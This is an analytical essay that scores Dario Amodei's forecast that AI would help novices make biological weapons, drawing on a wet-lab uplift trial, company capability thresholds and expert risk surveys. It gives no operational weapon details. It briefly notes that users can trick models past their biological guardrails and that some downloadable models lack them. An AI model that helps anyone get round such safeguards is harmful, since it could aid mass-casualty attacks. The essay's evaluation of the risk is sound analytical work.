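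With so few successes, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. The most likely explanation is that AI helped somewhat, though far less than the warnings had led people to expect.

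The trial also produced a good example of a checkable capability forecast, one with numbers, a test and a deadline. Experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Within months, both percentages turned out to be much too high. The forecasters may have been closer on the benefit of AI. They expected it to make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio is still inside the interval. If AI had truly doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

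Between the second week and the eighth, the participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. These ratings cast some doubt on Amodei's premise that the crucial knowledge was missing from the internet, though the tasks in the trial may not have required the knowledge he had in mind.

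Guardrails probably don't explain the failures, because the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. A real attacker would also face more obstacles, because Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the tasks.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that such obstacles multiply. If a project has seven steps and each has an even chance of working, the whole project succeeds less than 1% of the time, and she concludes that help with a few steps would leave the odds extremely low. Her argument is good as long as AI helps with only a few steps, but if it made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project's chance of success would rise about tenfold, to 8%. Hong and colleagues did not see gains multiply this way across the core tasks, where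 they estimated a ratio of about 1.3, but their trial was too small to rule out moderate multiplication.

In tests on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. "Uplift" is the field's word for how much AI help increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, and this study found a large uplift in answering questions.

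Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one difficult virology test, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, while the latest AI models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently got much less from the models than the models could provide. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the newspaper that in the laboratory the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices usually can't notice such errors, though an expert might have.

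### "Cannot rule out"

The companies' decisions came at almost exactly the time Amodei had named. In May 2025, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI treated a new product as "High" in biological capability, a label for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Both companies called the step a precaution. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

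"We can't rule it out" is a much weaker statement than "it can". Hong and colleagues also could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate, even though slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. A company that says this knows that its tests no longer rule out the danger, but it may not know whether the danger is real. Like an official, it has more to lose from missing a danger than from raising a false alarm, so precaution makes sense even at a low probability. A company could therefore have made these designations while believing that the capability had probably not arrived.

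They are still some evidence that it had. Suppose that tests would never reassure the testers about a dangerous model, and would reassure them about a harmless one half the time. A failure to reassure them would then double the odds that the model was dangerous.

But the companies' decisions to add safeguards should not be counted as separate evidence from the test scores, because Hindustan Times reports that results like those on the virology test influenced them. The laboratory trial suggests that such tests exaggerate how much a novice can do, and if so, the decisions rest partly on the same exaggeration. The International AI Safety Report 2026 adds little on this point, because it too relied on what the companies had said about their models. Its chairman was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had testified beside Amodei in 2023.

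### The third year

AI models improved a great deal in the year between the trial and the forecast's deadline. In the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for novel ones. In 2026 it treated CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published about six weeks before Amodei's deadline, Anthropic went further than "cannot rule out" and described Mythos 5 without safeguards as able to "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

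This is the closest thing to a confirmation from inside the company, but it concerns well-resourced groups, which were already the nearest to being able to attack. Amodei had warned that AI would widen the range of people who could. Aum Shinrikyo was well-resourced, and advice that corrected its mistakes might have made its attacks much deadlier. But a model that helps a rich cult with trained scientists would not necessarily provide everything needed by a person with neither money nor scientific training.

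SecureBio, a nonprofit that designs biological tests for AI, and the research organization RAND have since reviewed the trial's records to learn why AI helped so little. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer made several of the same consequential mistakes. They expect that trials with newer models could find that AI helps novices more.

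Their finding counts against Amodei at the start of his period, July 2025, because an AI system that gives wrong advice at an important step has not filled in that step. It counts in his favor at the end, July 2026, because better advice removes one reason for failure. It does not show that novices would now succeed, because Rodriguez and colleagues compared the models' advice and did not watch people try to follow it.

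The protection that the remaining difficulty offers depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and cannot easily write down. Olvera thinks most laboratory steps require it. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at one task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but hardly anyone in either group finished the whole core sequence.

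The newest models also seem to lack some of an expert's judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI could decide which experiment a laboratory should do next. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both newer than Amodei's deadline, met about 41% of the criteria. The test had only 20 problems, from drug discovery and genomics, and it compared the models' choices with a real laboratory's decisions, so a different but sensible choice could lose marks. Following known instructions also requires less of this judgment than research does, but a novice presumably lacks, among other things, the ability to choose the next step after a failure.

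### Companies grading themselves

Written thresholds are an improvement on "substantial risk". If a company says in advance what kind of help, to what kind of person, will trigger stricter safeguards, outsiders have something to check, and it is harder for the company to decide afterwards that a worrying result doesn't count. The 2008 commission published no such threshold for its forecast. A threshold can also lead to action before anyone is hurt, which an attack forecast can do only if people believe it.

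But Amodei's own company wrote several of these thresholds, tests its models against them and announces the results. Words such as "significantly" leave it considerable discretion, and it can rewrite a threshold before a model reaches it. In December 2025 Jassi Pannu told a House subcommittee that American companies could voluntarily report their safety evaluations to the government but that no federal law required them to (*Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*). Much of the evidence is also secret, for the same good reason that Amodei withheld the details of his 2023 study.

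It is hard to say which way self-grading would bias the results. The *Washington Post* story mentioned skeptics who thought that exaggerating the power of AI could help companies sell it, and a finding of danger would also support the chief executive's earlier warning. But such a finding brings costly safeguards and invites regulation. A company might therefore find it convenient to announce that its models have crossed a lower threshold and not a higher one. Anthropic's grades follow that pattern, but they would look the same if they were correct.

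The laboratory trial deserves more weight than the companies' grades. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the work began, and the people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The trial was not wholly independent, since the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped fund it and had a seat on its advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the main result was less alarming than several of those developers' statements. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results cannot settle what those available a year later could do.

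### Two verdicts

On a strict reading, Amodei forecast that by July 2026 AI would supply everything a novice lacked, so that untrained people could succeed. On a loose reading, he forecast that AI would supply most of the specialized knowledge, enough that developers could no longer rule out that it would seriously help novices. The newspapers' version, in which malicious actors use AI to develop biological weapons, needs a separate verdict.

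| Reading | By July 2025 | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: AI supplies everything, and novices succeed | No | Not shown |
| Loose: AI supplies most of the knowledge, and developers can't rule out serious help | Yes | Yes |
| Newspapers: malicious actors develop biological weapons with AI | No public case | No public case |

The loose reading is closer to Amodei's words about knowledge that people could not find on Google, and on that reading he was right and his timing was good. But he also said "all", and that many more people could become able to attack. Nobody has shown either, and the only laboratory trial of any size is evidence against both at the start of his forecast period. He did not forecast that terrorists would be making weapons with AI by 2026, and there is no public evidence that they are.

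His score depends on both the reading and the probability he meant by "substantial risk", which he did not state. If he meant 25%, his Brier score would be 0.06 if the event did not happen, as the strict reading suggests, and 0.56 if it did, as the loose reading suggests. If he meant 60%, the scores would be 0.36 and 0.16. An admirer can therefore get a better score for him by combining a low probability with the strict reading or a high one with the loose reading, and a critic can get a worse score by switching the probabilities.

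Researchers could still determine whether the forecast for July 2026 was strictly correct by repeating the trial with novices and that month's AI models. This would require the companies to keep those models available.

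## Warnings of AI-assisted biological attack, with and without dates

In 2025 and 2026, some warnings that somebody would use AI in a biological attack gave a date and others did not, as with the earlier warnings about terrorism.

Four prominent warnings of AI-assisted biological attack didn't say when one would happen. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that if many malicious people had "an easy way to kill millions of people", then "sooner or later one of them will do it". In June 2026 he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter on synthetic DNA, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The same month, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) issued a letter with a similar warning. On 13 October Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that biological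 weapons were the possible misuse of AI he gave the most weight, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

Two groups of experts gave dates and numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of the risk that people would cause a deadly epidemic in 2028. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 272 experts thought about 24 dangers from AI over the five years to late 2030.

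| Warning | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2026 | Major biological attack, perhaps with millions of casualties | None ("a few years of time") | "Serious risk" | Malicious people have easy access to the means |
| AI chiefs' open letter, June 2026 | Loss of the knowledge barriers that have stopped attackers | None | "Real possibility" | None |
| Office of Senator Ossoff, June 2026 | Malicious actors use AI to develop biological weapons | None | "Could" | No adequate safeguards |
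| McCallum, as LBC reported, October 2026 | Unsophisticated attackers become more capable | None | "May" | Guardrails fail |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | During 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% | For 1.5%: AI matches a top team of virologists on a test |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | Late 2030 | 21%, or 12% | For 12%: "pragmatic mitigations" |

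All six warnings come from prominent people or sizable panels, and their wording is public, though McCallum's comes from news reports. They illustrate the forms such warnings take, but because they are not a random sample, readers can't infer from them how common each form is or what most experts believe.

### A certainty that depends on access

Officials who called an attack inevitable argued that the means were spreading, that somebody wanted to use them, and that eventually somebody would. Amodei argues much the same but also explains why so few attacks have happened. He thinks that people who are able to release a plague seldom want to. Someone with the ability probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline to learn the skill. AI could change this by giving the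 loner the biologist's ability.

This argument improves on the older one because it fits a record in which almost no trained biologists attack anybody. Amodei can accept that record and still say that we can learn little from it about a world in which AI gives a loner patient, expert guidance.

Amodei's certainty also depends on attackers having access to AI, which somebody can deny. In the 1990s Cohen worried about information spreading over the internet, where nobody can recall it. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers, however, can refuse a request. Amodei writes that since mid-2025 Anthropic has used a classifier to block answers about biological weapons, which in some models adds close to 5% to the cost of running them. His "sooner or later" is therefore conditional, like Allison's claim that nuclear terrorism was inevitable on the current path but preventable.

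The condition is less secure than this suggests. Amodei concedes that users can trick any model into ignoring its guardrails and that some companies have no classifier, and he worries that others will remove theirs to save money. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to download, and they can't take the copies back. If one of those models could guide a novice through the whole process, access would be permanent and Amodei's warning would become an ordinary claim of inevitability.

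A second possible barrier is screening by the many companies that make DNA to order. US federal law does not require them to check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. This barrier barely existed at the time of the study, but legislators could create it by requiring companies to check orders.

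Amodei writes that even a very rare wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". That is true, but how soon it is likely to happen depends on the chance that a person with the means to attack will do so, which nobody knows. Suppose AI gives ten million people the ability to carry out an attack. If each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1%. At one in a hundred million, the risk is nearly 10%, and at one in ten billion, it is 0.1%. Surveys and police files could not show which of these three estimates is right.

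Amodei says the best objection to his view is that dangerous people may simply not use AI for a biological attack, and that he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Such an attack may infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at particular victims. It might also take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. Amodei replies that motives can change for any reason, and that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers are willing to spend a long time preparing. The second reply addresses patience, but it shifts his argument from loners back to organized groups, few of which have shown a lasting interest in biological weapons.

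He predicts less than his most quotable sentence suggests. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible. But he sees a "serious risk" of a major attack when the danger is "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". He does not say when those years begin or how large a serious risk is, so a critic in 2031 could not show that he was wrong.

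In 2023 Amodei gave the Senate a date by which AI would have certain abilities, but in 2026 he gave no date for an attack. This seems right, because AI abilities have followed measurable trends, while an attack may depend on one person's state of mind. He could still have given a probability of an attack.

### If the guardrails fail

McCallum was more careful than many of the officials who warned of terrorism before him. He said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he called the biological danger "not yet realised". Answering questions after the speech, he said "comparatively low sophistication actors" might become more capable if guardrails did not work as intended. He was also concerned that AI could generate pathogens nobody had seen before.

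McCallum also attributed the lack of such attacks to difficulty. Many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for the past 25 years, he said, but getting them "hasn't been easy". His account is more useful than the dirty-bomb warning that *The Observer* attributed in 2008 to Eliza Manningham-Buller, an earlier head of MI5, because he separates what his officers have seen from what they fear. His "not yet" will stop being true if they catch somebody using AI to make a pathogen.

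The part of McCallum's warning about the future cannot be scored, because he gave no probability and it would be hard to tell whether his condition had been met. Guardrails already fail in small ways whenever a user gets around one. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes him as saying that after 30 years of assessing threats he was "not easy to alarm". That experience is a good reason to trust him about reported plots, but a weaker one to trust him about a kind of plot that he says has not yet appeared.

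CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, whose assessments are meant to "separate the bluster from the realities". Even if its judgments stayed secret, the centre's analysts could attach probabilities and dates to them and check them later, as Mandel and Barnes did with Canadian intelligence reports.

The open letter of June 2026 forecasts a capability rather than an attack. The signatories saw "a real possibility that the knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons from bad actors "will meaningfully erode", but they called the evidence about present danger "genuinely mixed". They wrote that support for screening DNA orders "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments had recognized the case for it decades earlier.

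This allowed people who disagree about AI to sign, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and Richard Danzig, who in 2009 had declined to put a date on biological terrorism. It also protects the case for DNA screening if AI improves more slowly than the signatories expected. The 2008 commission had tied its program to a deadline, and when the deadline passed without such an attack, critics could use that against the program as well as the forecast.

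The AI chiefs were asking Congress to regulate the synthetic DNA industry, not their own. Several DNA makers signed too, including the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, and many of the largest suppliers already screened orders voluntarily.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, quoted the key sentence accurately for *Fortune*, but the headline said the CEOs were warning that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", which turns a possibility into a present fact. LBC's headline about McCallum kept his condition, whereas most editors in 2008 dropped the condition from the commission's forecast.

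Ossoff's warning is the least informative of the four. He writes that malicious actors "could" use AI in this way without adequate safeguards, which would be true at almost any level of risk. His letter also cites the open letter in its first footnote, so his warning should not count as a separate opinion.

### A yearly risk, with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's study avoids most of these faults. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78% of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. Participants then estimated the risk again for each of 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at solving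 problems with laboratory experiments, the experts' median estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

The event has a clear threshold and deadline, but it need not be an attack, since a "human-caused epidemic" could also begin with a laboratory accident. Investigators would also have to agree that people had caused the outbreak. Disagreement over whether people caused COVID-19 left the bet between Rees and Pinker unsettled.

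Most of the experts surveyed did not expect an AI model to match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met a second condition in the study, strong performance on long questions about biological weapons.

The experts probably took the test as a sign of how capable AI would be in general, rather than as a direct cause of danger, and they expected a world with such an AI to be some years away. A model that passed the test so early might be as dangerous as they imagined, or the test might be easier to pass than they realized. The yearly risk is therefore not necessarily 1.5% now, even though the condition has come true.

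The laboratory trial of mid-2025, in which hardly any novices finished the core tasks with or without AI, supports the second explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts and superforecasters to predict the results. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the outcome. Superforecasters had predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The 1.5% could still turn out to be right, since newer models may do better than those in the trial, but the test score alone does not justify it.

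Another pair of answers also suggests that the figures are rough. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% estimate for a good score on a test, even though it would be far more alarming if non-experts could make the virus. The experts may have thought influenza a poor weapon, or the difference may be noise. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on it.

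The most useful result is an estimate of how much safeguards would help. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza virus, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their guardrails and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. The 2008 commission gave no such estimate for readers to consider or critics to dispute.

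### Twelve percent, or one in five

The survey by MIT and the University of Queensland produced much higher numbers, partly because it covered a much broader category. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025, seeing each other's reasons between rounds. For each danger, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They put the chance of catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" by late 2030 at 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) if governments and companies added no new safeguards, and at 12% with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

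The category behind both numbers also covers computer viruses, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so neither number is the probability of a biological attack. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that emptied bank accounts and killed nobody could qualify. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". Many readers would have taken that as a forecast of mass death, but the experts did not make one.

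The method may also have raised the numbers. A person with no idea how bad the harm would be might spread his probability evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts weren't simply doing this, because their average severity for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49 out of 5, and an even spread gives 3. Still, an answer so close to 20% is somewhat suspect, like the answers near 50% in Lugar's survey. The average chance of catastrophe also stayed strikingly high, at 5% or more for all 24 dangers, even with the mitigations.

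Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and admit that some biases may have raised them. They found their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose check by which 12% would agree with 1.2%. They also warn readers not to combine the dangers as if they were separate. An AI-assisted biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and the second had its own figure of 21.5%.

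If the risk is constant, 12% over five years is about 2.5% a year, compared with 0.3% to 1.5% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The two panels do not necessarily disagree, because the institute asked about epidemics that caused deaths, so its figure should be lower. Its study is the better guide to the risk of biological attack.

### What five quiet years would show

Suppose nobody causes such an epidemic in the five years from 2028 through 2032. Someone who believed the yearly risk was 0.3% would have given this outcome a probability of 98.5%, and someone who believed it was 1.5% would have given it 92.7%. The outcome is therefore only about 1.06 times as probable on the lower estimate as on the higher one. A reader who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 48.5%.

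This is almost no evidence, because both sides expected five quiet years. The higher risk is five times the lower, which matters a great deal to a government deciding what to spend, but even at the higher risk, an epidemic in any five-year period would be a surprise. It would take about 57 quiet years to reach odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the lower estimate. Odds of 20 to 1 would take almost 250, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout, which is implausible for a technology that changes every few months.

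An epidemic would be far more informative than its absence. If people caused one that killed more than 100,000 during those five years, the odds in favour of the higher estimate would rise about fivefold, and our reader would give that estimate a probability of 83%. He would still not know whether AI had helped.

So if the five years to 2033 pass without an epidemic, that will not show that the pessimists were wrong or that the safeguards worked. In the institute's scenario, safeguards cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, and five years without an epidemic would barely help us tell which of those figures was right either.

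### What skeptics can fairly say

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, thinks current chatbots add little to the risk, but he also signed the open letter. These positions are consistent, because a person can doubt that today's models are much use to an attacker, expect later ones to be more useful, and want suppliers to check their orders in either case.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, divides the subject into two questions: whether chatbots help people find information and plan, and whether specialized biological AI tools help them design something new. It makes a broader complaint, describing the existing studies as early work that was often speculative or had weak and poorly documented methods. The laboratory trial has since answered part of the complaint about methods, and its main result was closer to what a skeptic would have predicted.

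According to Amodei, skeptics said in 2023 that everything a chatbot could tell an attacker was already on Google. When that became hard to maintain, they fell back on saying that chatbots offered only theory and were no help in getting a weapon. He replies that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial that summer does not rule out a doubling, but its confidence intervals exclude a tripling. Anthropic may have measured different tasks or tested more skilled people.

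He fairly points out that the objection has changed, but the new one can still be correct. Endy is making a weaker claim than the skeptics who said in 2023 that AI added nothing, so he does not have to defend theirs.

The best reply to the skeptics is that nobody should wait for an attack to find out who is right. By the arithmetic above, we would learn very little from years of waiting, and the event we finally learned from might be a catastrophe. Amodei makes a similar point when he calls the attackers' lack of interest "very flimsy protection".

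But this reply shows only that the absence of an attack is weak evidence of safety. It provides no evidence of danger, and people could say the same about any disaster that has never happened. Advocates of expensive safeguards still have to give a reason to think that the risk is 1.5% rather than 0.03%. Attacks are too rare to provide one, so it has to come from events that happen more often.

### Events to date and check instead

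Forecasters could put dates on several steps that would have to happen, or probably would, before AI made a biological attack much more likely. Each forecast in the table would need a deadline and a probability.

| Event to forecast | What it would help to settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In a new trial, a quarter of novices with current AI finish the core laboratory tasks | Whether AI gives untrained people the ability | The volunteers have a ready-made laboratory and no wish to attack |
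| A model that anyone can download matches the best closed models on biological tests | Whether companies can still deny access | Test scores can overstate what novices achieve |
| Independent testers fail to get past a leading model's biological guardrails in a fixed number of hours | Whether the guardrails work | The result depends on the testers' skill |
| Fewer than 5 of 38 DNA suppliers fill a disguised test order | Whether screening works | Attackers may find other sources |
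| A court convicts somebody who used AI while trying to make a biological weapon | Whether people with the motive are turning to AI | Successful secrecy would hide other cases |

Laboratory trials of ability would provide the strongest evidence for their cost. In the trial of mid-2025, 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks. That result is about 50,000 times as probable if the true success rate is 5% as it is if the rate is 25%. The eight-week trial therefore gave much stronger evidence about people's ability than five years without an attack could give about the likelihood of one.

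Ability is only loosely connected to attacks, however. The institute's forecasters thought that if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the probability of a human-caused outbreak would double. A skeptic who started at 0.3% would move to 0.6%. That increase is modest compared with the fivefold rise in novices' success, which suggests the forecasters think motive, materials and the other steps of an attack would still hold most people back.

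The last event in the table is the closest to an attack, and it resembles the failed attempts and purchases of restricted materials that JASON wanted to count in 2009. McCallum's centre would be well placed to keep such a count for Britain. One conviction would not prove that AI had made success likely, because the defendant might have followed bad advice. But several convictions in a few years would be hard to reconcile with the view that dangerous people have no interest in using AI this way.

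Some forecasters have already dated steps of this kind. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on a forecasting blog, gives median dates for several thresholds. The first is AI that can help experts acquire and use biological weapons, which its author thinks has already arrived. Such a timeline is useful only if the forecaster also says in advance how much passing each threshold would change his estimate of the risk of an attack. The institute's experts did this, so when AI passed their test about five years early, readers could see both that the experts had underestimated the speed of progress and how much they had expected this to raise the risk.
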